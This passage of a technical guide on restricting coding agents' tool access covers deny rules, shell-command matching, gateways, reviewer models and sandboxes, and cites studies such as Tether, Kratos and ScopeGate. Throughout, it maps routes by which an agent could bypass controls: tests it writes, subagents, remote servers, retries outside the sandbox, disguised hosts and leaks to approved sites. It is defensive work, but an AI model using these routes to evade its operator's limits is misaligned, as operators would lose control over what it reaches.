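| 1 | The agent has read the project's files | read_file |
| 1 | A project file contains code written by the agent | write_file |
| 2 | The agent's code runs on the developer's machine | Test runner, which needs a changed file |
| 3 | An HTTP request goes to an unapproved host | The running code, which has network access |
| 4 | None | |

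The agent can still cause the request after losing five of its seven tools. Without the shell, it can't run the tests itself, but in this case another program runs them.

This calculation never removes a condition after adding it, so it may report a route that fails in practice, such as one that needs a file an earlier step deletes. But if the records are right and the forbidden effect is missing from the final set, no combination of the recorded items can produce it. To see the routes, the operator notes which item added each condition and traces back from the effect. To test a proposed rule, the operator removes the calls the rule would block and repeats the calculation.

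As Takashita points out, a subagent with the same tools and rules as its parent can only do what the parent could already do. Denying spawn_agent therefore reduces what the agent can do only if subagents have tools or permissions that their parent lacks.

Takashita also compared this kind of check with the more common practice of searching for forbidden names. His trading application already had a test that searched one file for certain strings. He planted eight holes in a copy of the program, such as a forbidden call under another name or one reached through a helper function. The string test caught two of them, and a check that traced which functions could reach which others caught all eight. The perfect score is less impressive because he built the checker and chose the holes himself, but the string test's six misses show that a little indirection can defeat a list of names.

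### The routes in the running example

Six of the coding agent's seven tools can lead to an HTTP request to an unapproved host. For the trials, the operator sets up a web server of their own as a test host and leaves it off the approved list.

| Tool | Route to the request | After denying web_fetch | Harmless trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| web_fetch | Sends it directly | Closed | Fetch a page from the test host |
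| shell | Runs a program that sends it | Open | Request the page from a program |
| browser | Sends it when opening a page | Open | Open the page |
| issue_tracker | Its server fetches an attachment from a URL | Open | Attach a blank file from the test host |
| spawn_agent | A subagent uses the tools it inherits | Open | Have a subagent request the page |
| write_file | A program later runs or loads the file | Open | Add a test that requests the page |
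| read_file | None for HTTP | | |

Denying web_fetch leaves five other tools that can still reach the web. A firewall on the operator's machine could catch requests from the shell and the browser, but not the one from the issue tracker's remote server, which doesn't pass through that machine.

Each trial should ask for a differently named page, so that the test host's log shows which request arrived by which route. The operator should rely on the log, not the tool's reply, because a tool may report an error after the request has gone out. An entry in the log proves that the route is open, but an entry may be missing because the server was down or the model declined to try. Using a script to issue the tool call in the model's place rules out the possibility that the model declined. Li and colleagues used such scripts in their experiments on coding agents.

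Some actions, such as making a payment or deleting a customer's data, can't be tested harmlessly outside a test account. For these, the operator can check whether the harness would allow a call without running it. *Metis* did this for one change of state over five routes: a built-in writing tool, the shell, an alias for a tool, an MCP tool, and an MCP tool loaded by a plugin. The researchers prepared one allowed and one forbidden call for each route, and all ten decisions were correct. The permission check therefore treated the five routes alike on these calls, but the test didn't cover what a permitted shell command could do once it runs.

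### Removing every tool that declares an effect

In the session where the agent listed 143 tools, Takashita tried a more drastic version of the operator's deny rule. The agent sorted its tools by ten broad effects, from writing a file to contacting a person. For each effect, Takashita removed every tool that declared it except the shell, then asked whether the agent could still produce the effect.

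| Effect | Still reachable through the shell? |
|---|---|
| Write a file in the sandbox | Yes |
| Start a process | Yes |
| Reach the network | Yes |
| Change the code repository | Yes |
| Read secrets stored in the environment | Yes |
| Change an external service | No |
| Publish something | No |
| Reach a person | No |
| Start another agent | No |
| Act at a future time | No |

Five of the ten effects were still possible after the tools were removed. The other five need credentials that the shell didn't have, such as an account for sending messages. Takashita attributes the loss of those five effects to the missing credentials, not to the removal of the tools.

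In the reverse experiment, removing only the shell eliminated just one of the ten effects, reading secrets from the environment, because at least one other tool declared each of the other nine. An operator therefore can't secure this agent by denying only the shell or by denying everything except the shell.

The 43 tools visible at the start already covered all ten kinds of effect, so the hundred hidden tools added no new kind. The shell was the only visible tool that could reach the network, but six more appeared after the search. Someone who reviewed only the opening list and blocked the shell's network access would have left those six able to reach it.

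These figures come from one session in one environment. The agent classified the tools from their descriptions, and nobody ran them to check. The inventory leaves out the harness's permission mode, which blocked or flagged some calls, so it lists everything the tools could do, including actions the agent might not have been allowed to take. Takashita published the classification so that others can dispute individual entries.

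### Comparing the guards on different paths

Researchers had studied the same problem in operating systems before coding agents existed. On Android phones, apps call system services to perform sensitive operations, and each service checks whether the app has permission. Several functions may lead to the same operation, and *Kratos* (Shao, Ott and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that looks for cases where their checks differ.

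Kratos first builds a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and marks the security checks on each path. It then takes pairs of functions that apps can call, looks for a sensitive operation that both can reach, and compares the checks along the way. For example, Shao and colleagues found three paths to ending a phone call. One required system privileges, another required a permission to make calls, and the third required nothing.

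In Android 4.4's Wi-Fi service, two functions could change the phone's network settings. One checked three permissions, including one that no ordinary app can obtain. The other checked only the two that ordinary apps can obtain, so an app could call it to avoid the stricter check.

Shao and colleagues confirmed 14 exploitable vulnerabilities across six versions of Android, including two customised by phone makers, and 12 of the vulnerabilities affected at least three versions. Eleven of the 14 involved interfaces that were hidden from app developers but still present on the phone, much like the tools that an agent's harness doesn't show at first. Android's security team had responded to 11 of the reports when the paper appeared and rated each of those low in severity, so the number of inconsistencies is a better guide to how often developers forget a path than to how much harm resulted.

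Kratos needs no written policy because it compares the paths with each other. That makes it useful for large systems that nobody has fully documented, but it can't find an operation that is unguarded on every path. An operator who only compares web_fetch with the shell will likewise miss a rule that is missing from both.

Comparing checks can also raise false alarms, because two checks may look different but protect equally well. *AceDroid* (Aafer, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a Samsung phone where two functions install an app. One has more checks than the other, but an ordinary app can't pass either set. AceDroid translates every check into a small set of standard values before comparing the checks, such as "system" for privileges that only the system has and "normal" for permissions any app can get.

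It then combines the values by a rule that carries over directly to agents. If a caller has to pass several checks on one path, the strongest one counts. If a caller can choose between paths, the weakest path counts. Written for an effect e with the set of routes R(e),

protection(e) = min over routes r in R(e) of (max over checks c on r of strength(c))

Suppose the possible strengths, from weakest to strongest, are none, ask the user, and refuse. In the running example, web_fetch refuses the request but the browser has no check, so the protection against the effect is none. Adding a second check to web_fetch would leave the protection at none.

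Aafer and colleagues applied AceDroid to 12 versions of Android from several manufacturers and found at least 73 real inconsistencies. They built attacks for 27 of these, chosen from phones they owned, and the manufacturers reproduced more than 20. AceDroid found an average of 28 real inconsistencies per version, compared with 16 for their own simulation of Kratos. Translating the checks also cut false alarms between different manufacturers' versions from an average of 229 to 13. But Aafer and colleagues note that no authority defines how much protection a resource should have. A comparison can only show that two paths are protected differently, and someone who knows the purpose of the restriction has to decide which is right.

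### Chains of permitted calls

A chain of tool calls can break a rule even when no single call does. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, describe an agent that reads an internal document with one permitted tool and posts it to an outside server with another. They cite another group's study of 20 open-source agent applications, with 998 tools between them, which confirmed 365 vulnerabilities. Of these, 302 (83%) appeared only when the agent used more than one tool.

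The two-host restriction limits where requests go but not what they contain. If docs.example.com accepts public comments, the agent could read a password file and post its contents there without contacting an unapproved host. To prevent that, an operator needs to state a restriction on data flow, such as "nothing from the credentials folder may go to any host". The inventory then needs a condition for "the agent has read a credential" so that the calculation can combine it with the tools that send data.

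Testing tools in pairs isn't enough either. Schneider and colleagues describe three tools that may each run only in certain network zones. The first may run in zones A and B, the second in B and C, and the third in A and C. Every pair shares a zone, but no zone permits all three. The operator therefore has to test the whole set at once, which the reachability calculation does.

Refusing every suspicious combination in advance can block a lot of legitimate work. Schneider and colleagues built a system that merges the policies of all the tools in a session by taking the strictest value of each. On their catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies, its default mode rejected 79.2% of pairs of policies and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode, which tracks sensitive data instead of requiring clearance from each tool in advance, rejected 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These figures depend on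 the catalogue, but an operator who applied the default mode to a coding agent would probably block much of its ordinary work.

### Allowed services with a longer reach

A service that the agent is allowed to use can often do things that the agent is not allowed to do. The issue tracker's server can contact hosts on the agent's behalf, and a package index may fetch a library from a third party if it has no copy. If the agent can influence what the service contacts, permission to use the service gives the agent some of the service's access. This access doesn't appear in an allowlist of hosts, because the agent's request goes to an approved host and the service makes the next one.

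According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents being tested that July reached the public internet through an internal service meant to give them controlled access to software packages.

For every approved host, the operator should find out which other systems the host can contact, whether a user of the service can choose the destination, and whose credentials the host uses. The same questions apply to the browser if it is logged in to other sites. If nobody can answer them for a service, the cautious choice is to list it as able to contact any host. The operator can then decide whether the agent needs that service.

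### Why no list of routes is ever proved complete

A successful trial proves that a route exists, but no number of trials can rule out others. The reachability calculation gives a stronger result, but only for the items and effects on the list. It will miss any route that depends on a program nobody recorded or an effect nobody knew about.

Takashita ran into this when he tried his checker on a second program, a note-taking application that exposed 38 functions to its user interface. The first run reported three functions that could reach something dangerous, when there were actually 11. The checker had missed one of the ways that parts of the program send messages to each other, and it had not recognised an alternative spelling of a module's name. Neither mistake had shown up on the first program. All 11 functions turned out to be intentional, but an operator who trusted the first run would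 not have known that eight of them needed a decision.

In *Governed MCP*, Son (2026) presents Anima OS, an experimental operating system whose core checks the tool calls that agents make. An earlier version of the paper stated that this check covered all 123 paths from an agent to the system. Son withdrew that claim after rebuilding the test that lists the paths. The new list has 59 paths, and the check covers 43 of them.

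| Paths in the new list | Number |
|---|---|
| Covered by the check | 43 |
| Not covered, only read descriptive information | 5 |
| Not covered, reach no protected resource | 5 |
| Not covered, reach a protected resource | 6 |

The six paths in the last row are the serious gap, because they let programs store and fetch data or exchange messages. Son planned to add the check to them later. Son thinks the other ten uncovered paths need no check, but that again depends on the restriction, because an operator who wants to keep information secret may still care about paths that only read it. To interpret a figure such as "43 of 59", the operator needs to know what the other 16 paths do.

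Even the corrected list covers only direct calls between an agent and the system. Son excludes faults in the core and the hardware, and assumes that the software isolating the agents works correctly. Son describes the argument as one about the documented ways an agent can make calls, not a formal proof about the whole system.

A general-purpose tool such as a shell accepts any program, and no method can determine for every possible program whether it will ever send a request. So no one can list, even in principle, every command that would contact a host. Chen and colleagues likewise accept that no finite assessment can cover all the resources and environments of a general-purpose system, so they measured agents against a fixed list of outcomes.

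The operator can still make the list useful by grouping routes by what they have in common. Every shell command runs as a process on the operator's machine, and so does a test that the developer's test runner starts. One entry for "any process on this machine" covers them all, and a limit on what those processes can reach would also apply to commands that nobody thought to list. The issue tracker's server is outside that group and needs its own control.

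## Checking calls before they run

A call check decides whether to allow a tool call before the harness runs it, based on the call's name, arguments and context. The operator can put a check on every tool the agent has, but a check can use only the information the call provides. In the running example, some calls provide much more information than others.

| Tool | What the call shows | What the call can leave out |
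|---|---|---|
| web_fetch | The host, as part of the URL | A redirect from that host to another |
| browser | The address of the page | Requests that scripts on the page send |
| issue_tracker | The attachment's URL | Any further host that the tracker's server contacts |
| shell | The text of a command | What the programs it starts will do |
| spawn_agent | The subagent's instructions | The calls the subagent then makes |
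| write_file | The new contents of the file | Which program will run the file, and when |

### Removing a tool

The simplest check uses only the tool's name. The operator denies the tool, and the harness stops offering it to the model. This avoids having to interpret arguments, but it leaves other routes to the same action open and also blocks the tool's legitimate uses. A coding agent may manage without its browser, but it needs the shell to run its tests and package installer.

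The rule also has to use the right name. In Claude Code, the label a user sees for a tool can differ from the name that rules match, and a deny rule written with such a label blocks nothing. Anthropic says Claude Code warns at startup when a deny rule matches no known tool, unless the name in the rule contains an underscore. All MCP tool names contain underscores, so an operator who misspells the issue tracker's name gets no warning.

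### Matching arguments

A rule that also checks the arguments can separate permitted uses of a tool from forbidden ones. This works well when an argument names the resource. Claude Code's WebFetch rules match against the hostname of the requested URL, ignoring case. A rule for example.com covers only that host, and its subdomains need their own rule. A wildcard at the end of a name can't match across a dot, so it doesn't match domains an attacker could register.

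File rules need more care because several paths can lead to the same file. A symbolic link is a file that points to another, so a harmless-looking path can lead to a password file. Claude Code therefore checks both the path the agent requested and the file it leads to. A deny rule applies if either one matches, and an allow rule applies only if both do.

Permission rules can't express the restrictions that some tools need. For example, the operator wants the issue tracker to fetch attachments only from the two approved hosts. For an MCP tool, Claude Code accepts a deny rule on an argument's value from the command line but ignores one in a settings file. Such a rule can block particular values, but it can't block every host except these two, because an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. The operator needs another kind of check for the attachment's URL.

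### How Claude Code matches a shell command

The argument of a shell call is program text that may contain several commands, so Claude Code splits it into individual commands before applying the rules.

1. It splits the text wherever the shell would start a new command, such as at a semicolon, a pipe or a line break.
2. It strips a fixed set of wrappers, which are programs that run another program, for instance with a time limit. A rule for the project's test command therefore still matches when the model puts a time limit in front of it.
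3. It compares each part with the rules. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches, even one nested inside another command or a loop. The whole text runs without a prompt only if every part has permission, either from an allow rule or because it is on a built-in list of commands that only read.
4. If it can't parse the text, it asks the user. It always asks about text longer than 10,000 characters.

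Claude Code applies allow rules more strictly than deny rules. If a command begins by setting a variable, for example, a deny rule can still match the rest of the command, but an allow rule can do so only if the variable is on a list of those known to be safe. Uncertain matching usually leads to an unnecessary permission prompt. According to Anthropic's security page, Claude Code still prompts for text it can't fully analyse, even if an allow rule covers part of the command, although sandboxed commands can run without the prompt. If the operator chooses a mode that refuses commands instead of prompting, the agent may be unable to run some legitimate ones.

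The built-in list of wrappers leaves out tools that run a command inside a development environment, such as container tools. If an operator's rule allows every call that begins with one of these tools, it also allows any command that follows. Anthropic recommends a separate allow rule for each inner command.

### Why the text doesn't determine the effect

Suppose an operator allows a shell's network client to contact one site, using a pattern that matches the start of the command and the site's address. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile and lists variations that they miss. Reading the command text more carefully would help with some of these variations more than others. In its documentation, Anthropic also warns about programs that open files themselves.

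| Source of the mismatch | What happens | Would a better reading of the text help? |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | An option appears where the rule expects the address | Yes, if the check understands the program's options |
| Protocol | The address uses the encrypted form of HTTP and the rule names the plain form | Yes, if the check compares hosts |
| Variables | The command refers to a variable that holds the address | Only if the check can work out the variable's value |
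| Redirects | A server sends the client on to another address | No, because the server decides after the request |
| Programs that open files themselves | The command names a script, and the script names the file | Only if the check also analyses the script |

A deny rule that misses a variation of a request lets the request through, which is more harmful than the prompt or refusal that results when an allow rule misses one. Even when an allow rule matches correctly, the approved host may redirect the client to an unapproved one.

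For more reliable filtering, Anthropic suggests denying the shell's usual network programs and having the agent fetch pages through WebFetch, where rules match the host. Other programs in the shell can still send requests, so Anthropic advises adding a sandbox when the restriction must hold.

### Writing a custom check

Claude Code's PreToolUse hook can run a custom check before each tool call. It can deny the call, force a prompt or skip the prompt, but deny and ask rules still apply whatever it returns. Hooks can run for nearly every tool, so one program could check the host in a web_fetch call, a page the browser is about to open and an attachment's URL against the same list. This could enforce the attachment restriction that Claude Code's own rules can't express.

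The operator has to write that program, update it when tools change their arguments, and wait for it to run on each call. For the shell, a hook receives the full text of the command and can parse it more thoroughly than a pattern does. It still can't determine where a remote server will redirect the client. If it reads only the command, it also misses any request the agent has added to the project's tests.

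### Typed and generic tools

Calls to a generic shell tool are hard to check because the tool's only argument is a program. A typed tool has separate arguments for the things it acts on, such as the source and destination of a copy. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) compares the policies that an operator could write for each kind of tool.

In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a status report to an outside site, which it is allowed to do. It then copies a confidential inventory over the report and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, so a check has to take into account what happened between them. Sistla and colleagues write the restriction in Dogwood, an Amazon Web Services policy language whose rules can refer to earlier calls.

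| | Typed file tools | Generic shell tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the record of a copy contains | The source and destination | The text of a command |
| What the rule forbids | Uploading any file that received a copy of the inventory in the past 24 hours, unless something has since rewritten it | Uploading the report after one particular copy command |
| Effect of wording the copy differently | None, because the record still names both files | The rule no longer matches |

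The typed rule has limits too. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and from there to the report, the operator needs a second rule that connects the two copies. With m tools that can copy a file, covering chains of up to k copies takes

m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. Three such tools and chains of up to three copies already need 39. With the shell tool, even the rule for two copies is impossible to write, because Dogwood can't extract the temporary file's name from the text of a past command. Sistla and colleagues wrote these policies to illustrate the gap and to argue for their own system, and they didn't test them on agents.

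An operator who wants to check calls before they run could replace the shell with narrower tools, such as one that installs a named library from the approved index. This works only if a tool's arguments determine which resources the call will reach, and simple arguments don't guarantee that. A tool that runs the project's tests might take no arguments, yet it executes whatever the agent has written into the test files.

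### Running a command provisionally

Sistla and colleagues' own system, Tether, keeps the generic shell and makes its effects visible. Running a command shows what it does, but can also delete a file or leak a password. Tether therefore runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds outgoing network requests at a local proxy. It records the program's requests to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits the actions, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the network requests; otherwise it discards both.

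Tether also gives each file a sensitivity label L. When the agent copies a file, in simplified form,

L(destination) = L(source)

and the policy permits an upload to an outside site only if L(file) is no higher than "public". The label follows the inventory through any number of copies, so one rule replaces the growing list of patterns. Where Tether can't tell whether data moved, it assumes that it did. If a program reads one file and writes another, for instance, the second file receives the first one's label even if the contents are unrelated.

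Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether stopped all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. Fifty of the wrongly stopped runs involved unrequested edits to protected files, and 17 involved commands, such as a broad search, that opened secret files. The results cover only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. The team also refined Tether's policy using traces from these benchmarks, so error rates on unfamiliar work could be higher.

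The prototype doesn't follow database queries or processes that continue in the background, though its policy can block both. It decrypts web traffic only for the simulated services in the tests. It monitors only one machine, so it would detect the coding agent's tests contacting an unapproved host but not a request from the issue tracker's server.

### A program that misuses its own authority

The issue tracker's server has its own network access and uses it on the agent's instructions. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this kind of problem its name with a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The operating system let the compiler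 overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there.

Hardy asked whether the compiler should have checked the filename. It couldn't reject files in other directories, because users had good reasons to name them. Rejecting only the billing file wouldn't have been enough, because its directory held other sensitive files and might gain more. The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would write to the file using only that capability's authority.

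An agent faces the same confusion when it holds the operator's passwords and reads text from strangers. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that giving an agent a tool shouldn't authorise every use of it. (A "capability gate" here is a control over which tools an agent has, not a capability in Hardy's sense.) A refund tool may reject malformed account numbers, but an attacker's account number is well formed and passes that check. If the tool accepts whatever account the model supplies, the model's output in effect determines who may receive the money.

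Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All three let developers control which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. Developers can add such a check. In a demonstration with a simulated payment service, LangChain carried out a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's.

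Mellafe Zuvic's alternative, ScopeGate, refused the same call. It checks that the policy lists the tool, that restricted arguments have approved values and that any payment is within a ceiling. Some calls also need a key that prevents repeated payments. ScopeGate refuses any call that fails these checks or causes an error in the check itself. An early version accepted a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), because a simple comparison didn't find it to be above the ceiling. The corrected version stopped all 48 prepared attack variants and all 29 unauthorised attempts by a model that learned from earlier refusals. It also allowed all 10 legitimate calls, but that is too few to show how often it would wrongly refuse calls in normal use.

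In the running example, the operator could give ScopeGate the two approved hosts as the permitted values for web_fetch and for the attachment's URL. The shell is harder to restrict this way because its argument is a whole program, and the operator can't list every acceptable program. Following Hardy, the issue tracker could also accept an attachment's contents instead of its URL. The agent would then have to get the file with its own restricted tools and couldn't use the server's wider network access.

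None of this stops the agent from posting a secret on an approved site that accepts public comments. *DelegateGuard* (2026) includes a proof that a monitor which ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to an authorised destination that outsiders can see.

### A gateway in front of tool servers

A gateway is a service between the agent and its tool servers. It can filter the list of tools before it reaches the model and check each call on the way to the server. One gateway can apply the same policy to many agents, so the operator doesn't have to configure each harness separately.

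*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared enforcing tool restrictions at a gateway with stating them in the prompt. Each of 200 tasks tempted an agent to use a tool outside its assigned area. In one task, an analytics agent received an urgent refund request from someone claiming to be the chief financial officer. The models were shown between 71 and 182 tools. In one condition they had no guidance, in another the prompt listed the permitted tools and forbade the rest, and in the last the gateway removed the forbidden tools from the models' tool list.

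| Model | Forbidden tool chosen, no guidance | With rules in the prompt | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. The gateway checks the tool's name again when a call arrives, in case the model invents a name or copies one from injected text.

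The figures for prompts probably overstate how often these models would break the rules in practice, because Uppala required them to call a tool on every task. In a separate test, Uppala let them decline and gave them 100 requests that their permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With rules in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. None of the three is among today's strongest models either. Still, how well a prompt works depends on the model, while the gateway's filter works the same way with any of them.

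The gateway took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to prepare the tool list, and at most 4.4 milliseconds in 99% of requests. Uppala measured this on one machine. A busy network would add delay, but a model usually takes far longer to respond. A shorter list can also change how well a model works. On ordinary permitted tasks, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with prompt rules to 82.1% with the gateway, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%.

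Uppala's gateway trusts the token that contains the agent's role and the registry that sorts tools into areas. It doesn't protect against a tampered registry or a second agent with broader permissions that acts on the first one's behalf. Its policy also grants permissions by area of work, so an agent allowed to use payment tools could still pay the wrong person. In the coding example, the gateway would check calls to the issue tracker but not calls to the shell, the browser or the file tools, which don't pass through it.

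In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway that translates each call into an operation on a particular resource, so it can check more than the tool's name. The gateway can also remove records or fields from the reply before the model reads them. They note that hiding a tool isn't enough if the agent can still call it. If the translation doesn't cover one way of calling the server, the operator has to block that route or control it separately.

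Tests of the gateway used four models and simulated versions of two business services, Jira and ServiceNow. A run failed if protected data reached the model or its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the gateway reduced the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of tasks agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but many of the tasks fulfilled without the gateway involved a violation. The share of runs both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points. In four runs the agent still worked out a protected value the gateway had withheld, and in another it inferred information from the number of records returned.

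### Review by a second model

An operator can also have another language model judge each call. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model reviews actions in place of the user, while the operator's deny and ask rules still apply. Anthropic says that Claude Code approves some actions without sending them to the classifier. A reviewer model can consider the arguments of any call it receives, without needing a separate pattern for each tool. Chen and colleagues found with Gemini CLI that a reviewer can cover a large share of the routes if most calls must go through it.

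Sistla and colleagues tested an open-source version of auto mode on the same recorded runs as Tether, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer. They tested it with its default instructions and again with Tether's policy added.

| Benchmark | Check | Attacks stopped | Harmless runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 100% | 2.3% |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto mode | 86.9% | 35.3% |
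| MonitoringBenchHonest | Auto mode with the policy | 82.4% | 14.7% |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 100% | 5.0% |
| LinuxArena | Auto mode | 97.9% | 5.7% |
| LinuxArena | Auto mode with the policy | 98.6% | 1.7% |

The comparison favours Tether because it leaves out the runs that Tether couldn't model. It still shows weaknesses in the reviewer that matter for the two-host restriction. The reviewer allowed some requests to other hosts even though its instructions listed the approved ones. It could also give different verdicts on the same run, and it missed attacks inside scripts when the command line didn't show what the script would do. A reviewer is also a language model, so text that misleads the agent may mislead the reviewer.

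Of these checks, only a second model can judge the meaning of a permitted action. An agent allowed to edit a source file could add a hidden weakness to it without contacting a forbidden host or opening a secret file. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need this kind of judgement. In the coding example, a reviewer that reads the contents of a write_file call could detect a request to an unknown host in a new test. The later command to run the tests would not show that request.

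## Limiting what running code can reach

A test that contacts an unapproved host has to open a network connection through the operating system, which can block it even if nothing in the command that started the tests indicated that they would make the connection. This is an example of a resource boundary, a limit on what running code can reach regardless of which call started it.

To open a file, contact a host or start another program, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. All programs on a machine depend on the same limited set of system calls, so a boundary that controls those calls doesn't need a list of every program that might send an HTTP request, which nobody could compile.

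In the earlier notation, let I be the routes in R(e) that end with a process inside the boundary trying to reach the forbidden resource. The boundary removes all of I at once, including routes that nobody thought of. The operator still has to find and block the remaining routes,

R(e) \ I

which end somewhere else, such as on a remote server.

Checks in the harness can't limit what a subprocess reaches, because the harness has no control over the subprocess once it starts. Attackers often exploit this, according to *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* by NVIDIA's AI Red Team.

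### How a sandboxed shell works

Claude Code includes a sandbox for shell commands, which is off until the user turns it on. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, a built-in sandboxing framework, and on Linux it uses bubblewrap, a separate program that restricts which files a process can reach. Anthropic describes what happens when the operator turns the sandbox on, approves the two hosts and lets the agent run the project's tests.

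1. Claude Code starts the command inside the sandbox. Every process that the tests start has the same limits, and so does every process that those start in turn.
2. The operating system lets these processes write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any other folder the operator adds. It refuses writes anywhere else.
3. Network traffic goes to a proxy, a program that forwards requests for others. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and compares the name of the requested host with the approved list.
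4. The proxy forwards requests to the two approved hosts. If a test asks for a new host, Claude Code normally prompts the user. If the sandbox blocks the connection, the command's result names the refused host, so the model knows what went wrong.

An operator who wants the two-host list to be final has to prevent these prompts, because a user in a hurry may approve a third host. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a June 2026 version of the same documentation, says that such an approval adds the host to the allowed list for later commands. NVIDIA considers reusable approvals like this inadequate for exceptions to an isolation rule. For centrally managed machines, Anthropic offers a setting that blocks unlisted hosts without prompting the user.

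The sandbox lets the package installer download a library from packages.example.com but blocks a test in the same shell from reaching a third host. A rule that denies the whole shell would block both.

The file limits and the network limits depend on each other. When Anthropic introduced the sandbox, it explained that an agent without network limits could send out the user's login keys, and that one without file limits could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access. Users can turn off Claude Code's file limits and keep the network limits, but Anthropic warns that a command could then change Claude Code's own settings, or a file that runs whenever a shell starts, and have wider access the next time. This would violate Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. According to the June documentation, the sandbox blocks writes to Claude Code's settings files when the file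 limits are on.

OpenAI's Codex CLI also sandboxes shell commands in its stricter modes.

### What the shell sandbox leaves out

A sandbox around the shell doesn't apply to the rest of the agent. Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 lists several tools and processes that run outside it.

| Outside the sandbox | What it can still do | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in file and web tools | Reach files and hosts that the sandbox refuses to the shell | Write permission rules for those tools as well |
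| Local MCP servers, hooks and other helper programs | Act with the user's full access | Put the whole agent inside a boundary |
| Commands on an exclusion list | Act with the user's full access | Keep the list short and specific |
| Retries of blocked commands | Run again without the limits | Turn retries off |
| Every command, if the sandbox can't start | Act with the user's full access | Make Claude Code exit instead |

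The first row means that the sandbox's host list doesn't affect WebFetch, and that the Read tool can still open files in a folder the sandbox hides from the shell.

Some legitimate programs don't work in a sandbox, so when a command fails there, the model may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the permission mode, Claude Code asks the user, has the classifier model review the command, or denies the retry. In the most permissive mode, the retry runs without a prompt. An allow rule that matches a command also approves its retry outside the sandbox. An operator who just wanted to avoid prompts when allowing the project's test command has therefore also allowed the tests to run with no network limit. The strict sandbox mode setting makes Claude Code ignore requests for these retries.

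Commands excluded from the sandbox carry a similar risk. Claude Code matches them by their text and keeps a call in the sandbox unless every command in it is on the exclusion list. But if an excluded program follows instructions in a project file, the agent can edit the file and then run the program, which carries out the new instructions with the user's full access. Anthropic gives the example of a container tool that reads its configuration from the project folder.

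By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing or if it is running on Windows outside WSL2, the Linux environment that Windows provides. According to the June documentation, Claude Code shows a warning when this happens, but nobody may see it if the agent is working unattended. An operator who relies on the sandbox should use the setting that stops Claude Code from starting without it.

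Even inside the sandbox, commands in the June version could by default read almost the entire computer, including files that hold login keys and cloud passwords, and they inherited any passwords stored in environment variables. The October documentation describes a setting that blocks reads of credential files the operator names and removes environment variables the operator names before a command starts. The operator needs a separate rule to stop the Read tool from opening the same files.

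As of June, the proxy decided whether to allow each request based on the host name the program supplied, without decrypting the traffic. Anthropic warned that code in the sandbox might disguise its destination and reach a host outside the list, and that approving a broad site such as github.com could let code leak data. An operator who needs a stronger guarantee can instead use a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

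### Putting the whole agent inside

The operator can wrap the harness and everything it starts, instead of wrapping each shell command. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares several ways to do this. The lightest is the sandbox runtime, a package that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the whole Claude Code process. A container gives the agent its own files and network settings but normally shares the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't directly expose the host. NVIDIA recommends this separation where possible.

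The choice changes which routes to an unapproved host the operator has closed.

| Route | Sandbox around the shell | Container or virtual machine around the agent |
|---|---|---|
| web_fetch | Open, unless a permission rule closes it | Closed |
| shell, including tests the agent wrote | Closed | Closed |
| browser | Open, if the harness starts it outside the shell | Closed, if the browser runs inside |
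| spawn_agent | Closed for the subagent's shell commands only | Closed, if the subagent runs inside |
| issue_tracker's remote server | Open | Open |
| A test runner that the developer started separately | Open | Open, unless it runs inside |

The right-hand column applies only if a firewall blocks every host not on its allowlist. Anthropic publishes an example container with such a firewall, but a container without network rules would leave all these routes open.

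The test runner in the last row runs code that the agent wrote, but it inherits none of the sandbox's limits because the agent didn't start it. Anthropic notes that with any isolation method, an agent with write access to the project folder may still be able to modify project code. The developer can move the test runner into the container or review changed tests before running them.

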